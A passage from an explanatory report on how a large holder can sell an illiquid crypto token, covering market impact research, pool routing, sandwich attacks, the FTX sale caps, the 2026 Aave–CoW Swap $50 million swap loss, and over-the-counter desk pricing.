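*Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* is the market's total daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, and *Y* is a constant close to 1. The impact, also called the peak impact, is the average price change between the start and the end of the order.

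For an order of 10% of daily volume, with a daily volatility of 4% and a constant of 1, the peak impact is 0.04 × √0.1, or 1.26%. The average cost is lower because the first slices sell before the price has fallen far. If the impact grows as the square root of the amount already sold, the average is two thirds of the peak (Said 2022, *Market Impact*), or about 0.84%. On a $500,000 holding, that is $4,200. An order four times as large would have twice the percentage impact.

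This cost is hard to see in a single sale. If a seller spreads this order evenly over a day, ordinary price movements give the seller's average price a standard deviation of about 2.3%, nearly three times the average cost. Researchers therefore need hundreds or thousands of orders to detect the law.

#### Evidence for the law

*A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2015) provides the best evidence from crypto, and some of the oldest. It uses a record of all 13 million trades between bitcoin and dollars on the exchange MtGox from August 2011 to November 2013. The record had an anonymous number for every trader, which allowed Donier and Bonart to group the trades into more than a million metaorders, though 61% of these were single trades. Price impact grew with the square root of a metaorder's size over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes, with a constant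 of about 0.9.

MtGox charged most users 0.6% per transaction, which kept out nearly all professional dealers and arbitrageurs, and users mostly traded with one another. The same law holds there and on modern stock exchanges, so it probably does not depend on sophisticated intermediaries. It may therefore also hold for a token that such firms ignore, which is moderately good news for someone selling one.

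For stocks, the most detailed data come from Tokyo. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, used records from 2012 to 2018 that identify the trading desk behind each order. They found that the square-root law holds even for the single trades that make up a metaorder. It also held for artificial metaorders, which they assembled from unrelated trades by shuffling the traders' identities. They conclude that the impact is essentially mechanical, and that the market reacts to the trades themselves and not to what the trader knows. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, had already surveyed the whole exchange. Maitrier and colleagues report that the exponent in that survey stayed close to 0.5 for all stocks, even though the stocks had quite different distributions of metaorder sizes.

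An exponent of 0.5 means that impact grows with the square root of size, and an exponent of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to size. Said lists nine studies of stocks, futures, options and bitcoin, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.6. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovers the square-root law from artificial metaorders in futures on a European share index, again over a ten-thousandfold range. For the very smallest orders, though, impact may be proportional to size.

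The evidence for Apple shares is weaker. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026), by an independent researcher, infers 1,012 metaorders from 20 days of anonymous trading. It estimates an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out proportional impact but not, say, a cube root. Because the data do not identify traders, some of the inferred metaorders probably combine several people's trades. Vasaikar estimates that this doubles the measured constant, which is 0.69 before correction and 0.34 after.

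Barone and Lillo's results from 201 perpetual futures markets on Hyperliquid contradict the idea of a single law. Perpetual futures are contracts that follow a token's price and have no expiry date. The impact of TWAP orders grew with an exponent of only 0.30, so an order ten times as large had about twice the impact, compared with 3.2 times under a square-root law. The impact of other metaorders did not follow a power law. It was nearly flat for small orders, rose steeply for medium ones and levelled off for the largest.

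#### Whether slower selling reduces impact

The law weakens the case for slicing because its formula does not include the duration of the sale. Maitrier and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, impact depends on the total amount sold and hardly on the number of slices or the duration, provided the seller's share of trading is not too large. If so, a seller who already trades at a moderate pace gains little by stretching an order from two hours to six.

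This is consistent with the pool example. A single sale of 500,000 tokens leaves no time for new buyers to arrive, which is far outside the conditions in which the law holds. Selling in slices meets those conditions, but stretching the sale out further may add price risk without reducing the impact much.

The bitcoin data are mixed on whether slower selling reduces price impact. Donier and Bonart found unusually high impact when one trader accounted for nearly all the trading in a period. But for orders of the same size, impact rose as the trader's share of the market fell, which is the opposite of what slicing should achieve. They attribute this to traders often reacting to the same signal, so that during a slow order others also sell and push the price down. Among orders executed while other traders' buying and selling were balanced, slower execution did reduce impact.

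How far the price recovers afterwards also seems to depend on the reasons for the sale. Donier and Bonart review several earlier studies in which about a third of the peak impact disappeared after the order ended. But they and some other researchers found that the price recovered almost completely after orders unrelated to what other traders were doing. In the running example, if buyers reversed a third of the fall each slice caused and the rest was permanent, the ten slices would bring about $372,000, only $39,000 more than a single sale.

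#### Where the law is untested

None of these studies covers liquidity pools, and few of the markets they study resemble the market for an obscure token. The Tokyo data come from the hundred most liquid stocks and funds. Most metaorders there are between 0.1% and 1% of daily volume, and orders of 10% are rare, so the worked example of 10% is already near the upper end of the order sizes in the data.

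A holder of an obscure token may easily own more than the market trades in a day. With a daily volume of $500,000 and the same 4% volatility, the formula puts the average cost of selling a $500,000 holding at 2.7%. That estimate would almost certainly be too low for a seller who wanted to finish within a day, because the seller's orders would have to make up most of the trading, which is when Donier and Bonart saw the market break down.

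Researchers disagree about why the law holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025), and this makes it harder to extend the law to such cases. A recent derivation by Bonart assumes that a metaorder's average impact is about as large as the typical random price movement from the same number of trades. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this is not true in general, because in an ordinary random walk the typical size of the movement grows with the number of steps while the average movement remains zero.

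### Sales that others notice

Regular sales are easy to recognise. On a public blockchain, anyone can see that an address sells 50,000 tokens every hour and has 400,000 left. Even on the Tokyo exchange, where orders are anonymous, traders splitting up larger orders wait longer between trades, and Maitrier and colleagues think this is to avoid detection by professional dealers.

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) describes what can happen when other traders learn that someone has to sell. They sell first and buy back later at a lower price. This leaves fewer buyers when the seller most needs them, so the price falls further than the original sale would have pushed it, and the seller receives less.

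The pool example shows how much this can cost. Suppose a trader sells 100,000 tokens for $90,909 just before the slices begin, and no buyers come in between. The ten slices now bring $284,091 instead of $333,333. The trader then buys back 100,000 tokens for $41,667, making a profit of $49,242, the same amount the seller loses. A sandwich attack applies the same idea to a single trade.

Predators need tokens to sell, and their profit disappears if the large seller stops early or if other buyers raise the price before the predators have bought their tokens back. Competition among predators reduces what each can earn but does not help the seller.

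#### The case for announcing a sale

Some argue that a large seller should announce the sale in advance rather than hide it. Economists call this sunshine trading, and Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) gave two reasons why it might help. First, buyers offer less because they worry that the seller knows something bad about the asset. A seller who can show that the sale has another cause, such as a need for cash, should get a better price. Second, potential buyers may need time and money to prepare, and more of them will be ready if they know that a large order is coming.

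Barone and Lillo tested this on Hyperliquid, whose built-in TWAP orders reveal their direction, total size and duration as soon as the trader places them. They compared about 465,000 of these orders with 4.3 million metaorders whose plans were hidden. Under typical conditions, the visible orders had about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less impact at completion. Their lasting effect on the price was also about 5 basis points smaller. While a TWAP order was running, other traders added offers to the order book, especially on the side the order needed, and added more when the order was larger.

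Hidden metaorders were more expensive when visible TWAP orders in the same direction were already running, because their lasting price impact rose by nearly 1 basis point for every 10 percentage points of same-side TWAP volume in the overlapping flow. Barone and Lillo interpret this as the market growing more suspicious of sellers who don't announce their plans when harmless sellers do.

These results count against the view that predators always exploit visible orders, but they are less reassuring for a seller with a very large holding. Traders chose whether to use TWAP orders, so the two groups may differ in ways that the statistical controls miss. The median TWAP order was worth only about $9,100 and made up 0.45% of trading while it ran. The advantage was also concentrated in short executions. For orders that ran long enough for the market to trade 3% or more of its daily volume, visible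 and hidden orders cost about the same.

Even the average saving of nine basis points is only $450 on $500,000, while the predator in the pool example cost the seller more than a hundred times as much. That example is extreme, with a thin pool and no new buyers, but obscure tokens often trade in thin pools.

An announcement also works only if buyers believe that the seller has no bad news to hide. A pension fund can give a convincing reason for selling, but this is harder for the largest holder of a small token. White expected other investors to panic if they saw World Liberty's insiders sell, and an announcement would only make them panic sooner.

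Selling over time helps opponents of the sale as well as buyers. After the first of ten equal daily slices, the seller still holds 90% of the tokens. If the token's program lets its team block wallets, the team can stop the rest of the sale. World Liberty blocked Sun's wallet within days of its token's launch, so a seller in his position on a ten-day schedule might have completed only part of it. Selling everything at once would have left the team with no tokens to block, but it would have caused far more slippage.

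### The FTX sale caps

The FTX estate is an example of slow selling under court supervision. FTX was a centralized exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. To repay creditors, its managers had to sell its remaining tokens, which Forkast valued at about $3 billion.

On 13 September 2023, a Delaware bankruptcy court approved guidelines for selling FTX's tokens. *Galaxy Digital engaged to manage and monetize FTX digital asset holdings*, by Galaxy's lawyers at Davis Polk, reports that the court also approved an agreement for Galaxy Asset Management to manage the tokens. Huang and Pettigrove (2023) write that the plan was meant to limit the risk from volatile prices and maximise the value of the sales.

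The main safeguard was a cap on sales of $50 million in the first week and $100 million in each later week. Weeks ran from Saturday to Friday, according to Blockworks' *FTX can begin selling its digital assets, bankruptcy court rules*. At this pace, selling $3 billion would take more than half a year. The court permitted the sales but did not require them, according to CryptoSlate's *Bankruptcy court grants FTX permission to liquidate certain crypto assets*, so the managers could sell less or wait.

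Reports differ on how the cap could rise. Forkast writes that two committees representing customers could raise it to $200 million. According to Newsio, the committees could raise the cap by giving written approval, but a limit of $200 million required court approval. Of these reports, only CryptoSlate says that even raising the cap from $50 million to $100 million needed written approval.

Bitcoin, ether and tokens with ties to FTX insiders were outside the weekly batches. The managers could sell these after giving ten days' notice to the committees and to the U.S. trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies. The estate could also hedge by taking positions that gain value when a token's price falls. In Almgren and Chriss's terms, a hedge reduces price risk, so the seller can sell more slowly. Hedging works best for tokens with large futures markets, such as bitcoin and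 ether, and is usually unavailable to holders of obscure tokens.

The estate made only part of its selling plan public. The cap was known, so buyers could rule out a sudden sale of the whole holding. The details of the sales were confidential and went only to the professionals involved, so predatory traders could not tell which token would be sold next. Traders still watched for signs of selling, and Newsio's report links to another about a $10 million transfer from an FTX wallet that had set off fears of a sell-off.

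FTX could sell this way because a court had authorised the sales and its reason for selling was public. In return, a judge, two committees, a government official and an outside manager had a say over its sales. A seller of tokens on a decentralized exchange does not need these permissions, but cannot offer buyers the same reassurance.

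## Splitting the order across exchanges and aggregators

A seller who does not want to wait for new buyers can split the order across several exchanges to reach more of the existing ones. The price in each pool or order book then falls less, and an aggregator can carry out all the parts of the sale in a single transaction.

### Dividing a sale between two pools

Suppose the token in the running example also trades in a second pool with 250,000 tokens and $250,000, a quarter of the first pool's reserves. The seller of 500,000 tokens gets the most by selling 400,000 in the larger pool, for $285,714, and 100,000 in the smaller one, for $71,429. The total is $357,143, compared with $333,333 from the larger pool alone, and slippage drops from 33.3% to 28.6%.

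After this sale, the spot price is $0.51 in both pools. If it were higher in one, the seller could have earned more by selling a few more tokens there and a few fewer in the other. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (Xi and Moallemi, 2026) shows that, for any number of pools, every pool the seller uses should end at the same spot price, or marginal price, as long as each additional token sold in a pool brings in less than the one before. A pool that starts below this price should get nothing. For example, if the second pool quoted $0.40 from the start, the seller should ignore it, because even the last of the 500,000 tokens brings $0.444 in the first pool.

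Splitting the order equally, with 250,000 tokens sold in each pool, brings $325,000. This is less than selling everything in the larger pool, because the price in the smaller one drops to $0.25. Small errors matter much less, since missing the best split by 50,000 tokens loses roughly $4,000 to $5,000.

With many pools, software can find the common price by trial and error. If both pools in the example end at $0.60, they absorb only about 364,000 tokens, so the price has to go lower. At $0.50 they would absorb about 518,000, more than the seller has. Xi and Moallemi's algorithm repeatedly halves the range between a price that is too high and one that is too low, and here it would arrive at $0.51.

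Each additional pool also raises the transaction fee, because Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. The second pool adds $23,810 to the proceeds of selling 500,000 tokens, but only about $20 for 10,000 tokens and 20 cents for 1,000. If using the second pool costs $5, it is worthwhile only for sales of more than about 5,000 tokens. Xi and Moallemi calculate the best split for every possible combination of pools and pick the one that leaves the most money after fees. Four pools have only 15 combinations, but each further pool roughly doubles the number, so this method would be too slow for hundreds of pools.

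A sale that has to pass through ether or another token on the way to a stablecoin can often take several routes. Zhang and Tessone (2025), in *Extensions of a Line-Graph-Based Method for Token Routing in Decentralized Exchanges*, tested how much it helps to split an order across many such routes. Their method divides the order into equal parts and sends each along the best route that remains after the previous ones, without waiting for prices to recover. They applied it to actual reserves of Uniswap v2 pools connecting about 100 tokens. With the reserves of 30 October 2023, splitting a $10,000 trade returned over 20% more than using a single route in about a fifth of cases.

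That is a large gain on a small order, which suggests that some of these pools were very shallow. But Zhang and Tessone count only the tokens received, so the fees for a more complicated route would reduce the gain. They also selected pools with deeper liquidity before testing, so the result is less informative about the thinnest tokens.

### Existing depth and shared buyers

The two pools in the example work exactly like one pool with 1,250,000 tokens and $1,250,000. The gain comes from the additional $250,000 that other people have deposited, which the seller reaches by splitting the order. If the original $1,000,000 were spread over five smaller pools, the best split would again bring in $333,333. To get slippage down to 5%, the seller would need 33 more pools the size of the second one.

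Arbitrageurs bring the pools' prices back together even when the seller does not split the order. If the seller puts all 500,000 tokens into the larger pool, the price there drops to $0.444 while the price in the smaller pool stays at $1. An arbitrageur can then buy 100,000 tokens from the larger pool for $47,619 and sell them in the smaller one for $71,429, which brings both prices to $0.51. The arbitrageur's profit is $23,810, exactly what the seller would have gained by splitting the order.

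This also means that selling in one pool can lower the price in another before the seller uses it. Suppose the seller sells 400,000 tokens in the larger pool one day and plans to sell the remaining 100,000 in the smaller pool the next. Overnight, an arbitrageur buys 80,000 tokens from the larger pool and sells them in the smaller one, and the price in both settles at $0.57. The second sale then brings in about $44,000 instead of $71,429. Selling in both pools at once avoids this loss, but any later sale in either pool still meets the same buyers at a lower price.

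A seller who combines splitting with a TWAP order still needs new buyers between slices. After the best split, it takes $357,143 of buying to return both pools to $1, which is the same amount the seller took out.

Order books on centralized exchanges can add depth, and arbitrageurs connect them with the pools as well. However, a seller has to open an account and pass identity checks at each exchange, and each one can refuse the customer or stop a withdrawal. An obscure token may not be listed on any centralized exchange.

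### How close actual trades come to the best route

Xi and Moallemi measured how well traders and their software divide orders. They reconstructed 2.98 million trades between WETH and USDC, made on Ethereum between March 2024 and July 2025 and together worth about $120 billion. WETH, or wrapped ether, is ether in a form that exchange programs can handle like any other token. For each trade, they calculated what the best possible split among four Uniswap pools would have returned at the moment of execution and compared that with what the trader received.

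On average, traders received 2.02 basis points less than the best route would have given them after transaction fees, or about $24 million in total. The typical trade lost little or nothing, but a small number of very bad ones raised the average loss. Trades below $1,000 tended to lose the largest percentages. Trades above $10,000 were usually close to the best route, but because of their size they still accounted for a good part of the dollars lost.

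Most of the shortfall came from ignoring pools. Trades used fewer than a third of the four pools on average, so most went through only one. Excluding transaction fees, the total shortfall was $21.4 million, of which Xi and Moallemi attribute $6.58 million to dividing the order badly among the pools the trader used. They also give the loss from bad division as 0.05467 basis points, which would be only about $660,000 on $120 billion, so one of the two figures seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Ignoring pools cost more under either figure.

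Most of the money went through programs other than the well-known aggregators, so the average doesn't measure how well those aggregators perform. Xi and Moallemi identified trades by five widely used routers, the programs that divide the orders, and these handled only 5.6% of the dollar volume. The five routers' combined shortfall was $1.89 million, or about 2.8 basis points.

#### Outdated information

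A router has to plan a trade before the exact pool reserves at execution are known. To measure the cost, Xi and Moallemi recalculated the best routes using reserves from the end of the previous block. These routes returned 1.29 basis points less than routes based on the reserves at execution, or $15.5 million over the full sample. With transaction fees included, the difference was 1.78 basis points. Using reserves two or more blocks old reduced returns further, but each additional block added less to the loss.

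No router can avoid this cost completely, since other people's trades may come first in the next block. But if the five identified routers had planned every trade with the algorithm and the latest reserves available, they would have recovered about $0.77 million of their $1.77 million shortfall before transaction fees.

#### Thin tokens

The figure of two basis points measures the shortfall from the best route, not from the spot price. A trade through a token's only pool has no routing shortfall, even if its slippage is 90%. In the running example, selling everything in the larger pool falls 667 basis points short of the best split, and the best split has slippage of 2,857 basis points.

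WETH–USDC is also among the easiest pairs to trade. The average trade in the sample was about $40,000, in pools that professional arbitrageurs watch constantly. Someone selling half of a small token's supply has fewer pools to choose from and drains much of each. Better routing could increase such a seller's proceeds by a larger percentage, as Zhang and Tessone's results suggest, but only if there is a second pool worth using.

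### Sandwich attacks

An order can lose money if someone else sees it before it executes. Ethereum transactions normally wait in a public area called the mempool before they are included in a block. In a sandwich attack, a trader finds a large pending order, trades in the same direction just before it, and reverses the trade just after. If the pending order is a sale, the attacker sells before it at a higher price and buys back after it at a lower one.

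In the running example, an attacker who sells 100,000 tokens just before the single sale and buys them back just after makes $49,242 at the seller's expense, as much as the predator made from the ten slices. The slippage tolerance setting limits this loss. If the seller expects $333,333 and sets a 1% tolerance, the sale fails if it would bring in less than $330,000. The attacker can then sell only about 6,000 tokens beforehand and makes at most $3,333. A much tighter tolerance would reduce the attacker's profit further, but an ordinary price movement could then make the sale fail too.

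Xi and Moallemi looked for trades that fell between two opposite trades in the same block, apparently made by the same party. They found about 10,300 among 3.36 million trades, or 0.3%. Because attackers prefer large orders, these made up 1.1% of the dollar volume. The results vary widely between routers.

| Router | Trades sandwiched | Dollar volume sandwiched |
|---|---|---|
| Uniswap Universal Router | 0.2% | 6.1% |
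| 1inch v4 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 1inch v5 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Odos v2 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| CoW Swap | 0.002% | 0.005% |

Only one of the roughly 43,000 CoW Swap trades was a victim. Xi and Moallemi attribute this to how CoW Swap handles orders. Third parties called solvers compete to find and carry out the best route for an order. They settle orders in batches and can send them to block builders privately instead of through the mempool. Many users of Uniswap's router, by contrast, submit their trades publicly.

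Sandwiched trades fell tens of basis points short of the best route, while other trades typically fell short by only low single digits. Some of that difference may come from volatile markets, which attract attackers and make routing harder. Xi and Moallemi write that separating the two effects needs further work. Their method covers only four pools, so it would miss an attack elsewhere on a route.

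### The Aave–CoW Swap trade of 12 March 2026

On 12 March 2026, someone used CoW Swap to exchange $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), many consider it the largest loss of its kind on decentralized exchanges. The trader was buying tokens, but the arithmetic is the same for a seller, whose tokens take the place of the dollars.

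The trader had deposited USDT, a dollar stablecoin, in the lending program Aave and wanted to convert the deposit to AAVE, Aave's own token. Aave's website offers such conversions and sends the orders to CoW Swap.

#### The route

Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* traces the route from public records. The winning solver took the USDT out of Aave and sold all of it in one Uniswap v3 pool for 17,958 WETH. It then sold all the WETH for AAVE in a single pool on SushiSwap, another decentralized exchange, although that pool held only about $73,000 in total.

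The first of these trades lost roughly a quarter of the $50 million before the order reached SushiSwap, since Coin Metrics values the WETH it bought at about $38.2 million. Rekt's anonymous article *Price Impact Kills* calls the pricing of this step normal, but the trader paid about $2,800 per WETH when the market price was well below $2,400. Even a pool for one of the most heavily traded pairs was too small to take $50 million at once without a large loss.

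The second trade lost nearly all the remaining value. Rekt lists the SushiSwap pool's reserves just before the trade as 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 WETH, so the order was more than 1,000 times the pool's WETH. Under the constant-product rule, the trade should have bought 99.9% of the pool's AAVE, or about 331.3 tokens, and Coin Metrics reports 331. The trader received 327 because the solver's route produced about four more tokens than it delivered. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000* values this surplus at $452.

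#### Where the money went

The pool now held almost 18,000 WETH and hardly any AAVE, so the next person to sell AAVE there would get far more than the market price. An arbitrage bot bought 128.57 AAVE elsewhere with borrowed WETH and sold them to the pool for about 17,900 WETH, or about 139 WETH per token, when the market price was about 0.054 WETH.

The bot kept only 4,824 WETH, worth about $10 million. It paid another 13,087 WETH to Titan, the company that assembled the block, for the right to trade directly after the order. DL News estimates that Titan made at least $35 million from the incident and that arbitrage bots made about $13 million in total. Other estimates differ by a few million dollars.

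The bot collected the money after the trader had lost it, as an arbitrageur would after any large sale. According to Rekt, the trader's order came before the bot's in the block, and nobody had touched the SushiSwap pool beforehand. The pool's untouched reserves explain the 331 tokens almost exactly, which supports this account. Coin Metrics instead describes a sandwich attack in which the bot bought AAVE first to push up its price. But it also reports that all the bot's steps took place in one transaction, which could not have come both before and after the trader's.

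#### The two post-mortems

Aave and CoW published separate accounts on 14 March. They agree on the sequence of events but not on what mattered most.

*CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, by yyctrader, reports that Aave named routing a large trade through an illiquid market as the main cause of the loss. Aave also pointed out that its website had warned of a 99.9% price impact. The trader, using a mobile phone, had ticked a box accepting a possible loss of 100%.

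Aave distinguished this price impact from slippage as trading interfaces use the term, and the tolerance setting limits only slippage. Rekt reports a tolerance of 1.21% and a minimum of 324.94 AAVE. The trader received slightly more than that minimum, so the setting worked correctly, but the quote was already disastrous.

CoW described a series of failures in its own system. Three solvers had offered quotes, the best of which would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million. But CoW's software checks each quote with a simulated trade, and the better ones failed because of an outdated limit of 12 million units of gas. The only quote to pass was for about 329 AAVE, and the website used it to set the lowest amount the trader would accept.

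When solvers then competed to carry out the order, one that CoW calls Solver E found a much better route and won two auctions in a row. It submitted neither transaction and then stopped bidding, so a worse offer won the next auction. CoW's system could not detect this pattern.

CoW also thought a leak had probably helped the bots profit from the trade. The winning solver had sent the transaction through a private channel, but the blockchain explorer Etherscan gave it a label that normally appears only after a transaction has been in the public mempool. CoW was still investigating when it published.

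#### Bad routing and missing depth

CoW's failures explain only a small part of the loss. Its own figures imply that the trader would still have lost about 90% of the money at the best quotes. Bad routing cost the trader at most $5 million to $6 million, and the trader lost the other $45 million or so because the order was far too large for the market.

Even that may overstate what better routing could have saved. Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* reports that the best rejected route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction. Rekt also writes that the route would have failed. If so, the outdated limit was still a fault, but the route it rejected was unusable. It is unclear whether Solver E's route had the same problem.

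The order also had to execute in full or not at all, so a solver could not fill the first part at a reasonable price and leave the rest. Coin Metrics recommends spreading orders of this size over time as well as across venues. Spreading the order over time would have given sellers of AAVE a chance to arrive, which no route within a single block could do.

Some people dispute that the trader's consent settles the matter. Ehsan, a blockchain researcher quoted by DL News, argues that Aave's website made the swap look safer than the order the trader signed. Nikita Ovchinnik, head of a company that acts as a solver on CoW Swap, says an interface handling such an extraordinary order should guide the user to a suitable way of trading instead of showing a checkbox. CoW itself called the checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M."

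### Who can see or stop a split order

Even on decentralized exchanges, splitting a large order well usually means relying on other people again.

#### Solvers and private channels

Solvers see an order before it executes, and they can decline it or fail to deliver. CoW admits only approved solvers, according to MixBytes' *Modern DEXes*. Each must post a substantial bond, which CoW can confiscate for misconduct. The bond discourages cheating, but it did not make Solver E submit its transactions in March. A seller who depends on solvers needs at least one that is able and willing to fill the order, and for a thinly traded token, only one may have a usable route.

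Private channels protect a pending order from sandwich attacks only as long as everyone who handles it keeps it secret. The Block reports that Aave and CoW had advertised their partnership partly as protection against such attacks. The trade may have leaked anyway. A leak would have mattered less here than for a seller with a better quote, because the trader's minimum was already close to zero. Sandwich attacks are nearly absent among CoW Swap trades, which is good evidence that the protection usually works for ordinary orders.

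#### The public record

This secrecy ends once the trade is in a block. Anyone can then see which address sold the tokens, which pools took part and what the seller received. Splitting the order across five pools does not make it look like five smaller sellers, since all the parts can be in the same transaction. Xi and Moallemi reassembled nearly three million orders by grouping trades with the same transaction identifier, and recognised the five routers by their addresses. Coin Metrics could follow the March order through every step and name the addresses that profited.

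Other investors learn of a large holder's sale at once, whichever route the seller takes. A single split sale finishes before they can react, but a series of them has the same weakness as any slow sale, because they can still see the remaining balance.

#### Websites

Most people reach these exchanges through a website, and its operator decides which trades to offer. After the March incident, Aave announced Aave Shield, which blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns it off in the settings. An earlier version of the website had a hard limit of about 30%, according to Marc Zeller, who led a group that worked for Aave's governing organisation and had fallen out with the company behind the website. Rekt reports that this limit was missing after a redesign in December 2025. LlamaSwap, a free aggregator, refused the March trade when its founder tried it.

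Crypto Valley Journal's *Aave user swaps $50 million in USDT into $36,000 with a single* notes that such safeguards exist only in the interface. The programs behind it carry out any valid order, however bad the price.

Operators can use the same position to screen wallets. Before offering a trade, a website can check the user's address against lists of sanctioned addresses or addresses that have received stolen funds, and refuse to serve a match. The operator does not need to know who the user is, as a bank would, because the address and its history are public. Screening can therefore stop an anonymous seller whose tokens have a suspicious origin, but it lets through an anonymous seller with no such history. It can also block an innocent user who has received tokens from a listed address.

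A website that refuses a seller does not take away the tokens or change the pools, so its power is weaker than World Liberty's ability to block Sun's wallet. But the history that led to the refusal stays on the ledger, where an exchange or dealer can find it when the seller later tries to exchange the proceeds for dollars.

A trader may have to verify their identity even to receive a refund. Aave charged the March trader a $110,368 fee and offered to return it, but Rekt reports that Aave wanted to verify the trader first. The trader had not contacted either company by the time the post-mortems appeared.

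## Selling privately through an over-the-counter desk

A large seller can also sell the whole holding through an OTC desk. No pool or order book has to absorb the tokens at that moment, so the seller does not push the price down while selling. The desk buys at a discount or charges a commission, and a regulated desk has to identify the seller.

### Dealers and brokers

Some desks act as dealers, buying the tokens with their own money and reselling them later at their own risk, so the seller knows the price as soon as the two sides agree. Other desks act as brokers, finding buyers for a commission while the seller bears the risk of a falling price until the last token is sold. Many firms offer both services.

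A broker can also sell in slices or across several exchanges, like any other seller, so some tokens in an "OTC sale" may still reach the public markets.

Most economic research on private deals concerns company shares. Economists call a large trade a block, and the network of brokers who negotiate blocks off the exchange the upstairs market. *Upstairs Market for Principal and Agency Trades* starts from the hypothesis that dealers will not put their own capital into a trade if they think the client knows something they do not. Its findings suggest that investors also rely on brokers to screen out orders from better-informed clients. A seller whom the desk distrusts may therefore get neither a firm bid nor a broker's help.

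### From request to settlement

A client first opens an account and passes the desk's identity checks, then asks for a quote on a number of tokens. Clients sometimes ask for both buying and selling prices so that the desk does not know which way they want to trade. For bitcoin, the desk can answer within seconds, and the quote expires quickly because the market keeps moving. For an obscure token, the desk first has to work out whether anyone would buy it.

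After accepting, the client sends the tokens to the desk's address and the desk sends dollars to the client's bank account. Unless a third party holds both, one side has to deliver first and trust the other. A blockchain transfer is practically irreversible, so a client who delivers first depends on the desk's honesty and solvency. The desk can check the tokens' history on the public ledger before it pays.

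The exchange Gemini automated part of this process in 2018. *The information content of delayed block trades in cryptocurrency markets* (Galati and De Blasis, 2024) describes how it works. A customer states the quantity, the direction, a price limit and the smallest acceptable partial trade. Approved dealers see only that smallest quantity and the current midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Each dealer has to guess the direction and enters an order to buy or to sell. After one minute, the system matches the customer with the best-priced order on the opposite side and cancels the rest. Gemini publishes the trade ten minutes later.

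### How a desk sets its bid

In the running example, any bid above $333,333 brings in more than selling all 500,000 tokens to the pool at once. A desk that resells the tokens in ten slices can expect about $445,000 if buyers bring the price halfway back to $1 after each sale.

The desk will usually bid less than $445,000 because it has to pay staff and fees and bears the risk that the price falls while it holds the tokens. If it sells one slice a day, its proceeds have a standard deviation of about $34,000 at 4% daily volatility and $169,000 at 20%. The table leaves out other costs and assumes the desk wants an expected profit of half this standard deviation.

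| Desk's situation | Highest bid | Discount from paper value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a buyer who will pay $0.95 per token | $475,000 | 5% |
| Resells over ten days, 4% daily volatility | $428,000 | 14% |
| Resells over ten days, 20% daily volatility | $361,000 | 28% |
| Same, with a 10% chance that the tokens become worthless | $316,000 | 37% |

In the last case there is no deal, because the pool pays more. If the desk puts the chance that the tokens will turn out to be worthless above about 25%, it cannot match the pool even if it ignores every other risk. This is a practical concern for a token whose team can block wallets, since the team might freeze tokens it believes were stolen.

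A seller who can wait might earn $445,000 by selling in slices without a desk. Accepting $428,000 from a desk makes sense if the seller would rather have a certain sum now. The table shows the most a desk could pay, but a desk may offer much less. If it knows the seller's only alternative is the pool, its first offer might be $340,000.

The two sides can also agree on a pricing formula instead of a fixed price. Kellogg Insight's *How Should Investors Price a Block Trade?* (2024) summarises a model by Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, in which the best formula for shares puts extra weight on the opening and closing prices and spreads the rest evenly. This resembles the bucket schedule, which has large trades at either end. Crypto markets never close, so the two sides would have to choose when the measuring period starts and ends.

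#### Suspicion of the seller

A desk, like the buyers in Admati and Pfleiderer's argument for announcing a sale, bids less if it worries that the seller has bad news, which hurts sellers who just need cash. *Equilibrium Block Trading and Asymmetric Information* (Seppi, 1990) examines when an institution that just needs cash would rather trade one block than split it into smaller trades. According to Galati and De Blasis, Seppi's theory and a related one by Grossman imply that private trades come mostly from people who can convince the other side that they are selling for cash rather than because of what they know. A desk can learn this from a long relationship with a client, whereas a pool gives everyone the same price.

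The desk also needs to know how many tokens the client has left. Suppose a holder of 1,000,000 tokens sells half to the desk and then the other half to the pool. The pool's price falls to $0.444, and the desk's 500,000 tokens would fetch only $166,667 if it sold them at once. A client can promise not to do this, but the desk would have to enforce the promise, and it can check the ledger only for addresses it can connect to the client.

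#### Buyers who are not in the market

A desk's best reason to bid more than $445,000 is that it knows a buyer. Grossman (1992), in *The Informational Role of Upstairs and Downstairs Trading*, assumes that investors do not follow every market all the time and that dealers remember what their customers might want. He calls this potential demand "unexpressed" because the investors have not placed an offer anywhere.

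Some large buyers deliberately stay out of public markets, because displaying a large offer to buy gives other traders the option of selling to them whenever bad news arrives. Galati and De Blasis cite Madhavan and Cheng's argument that private markets mainly help these cautious buyers, by arranging trades that might not happen in public.

Keim and Madhavan (1996), in *The Upstairs Market for Large-Block Transactions*, turn the search for such buyers into a formula. In their model, a broker looks for *n* buyers to share a block of *Q* shares. Each buyer takes *Q*/*n* and wants a discount in proportion to that amount, because a larger position is riskier:

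discount = ρ × σ² × *Q* / *n*

Here ρ measures the buyers' dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the asset's value. Doubling the number of buyers halves the discount, but finding them costs δ × *n*^γ, where δ sets the general level of search costs and γ measures how steeply they rise. The broker keeps searching until the next buyer would cost more to find than the better price is worth. The discount then grows with the size of the block as

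discount = *K* × *Q*^((γ−1)/(γ+1))

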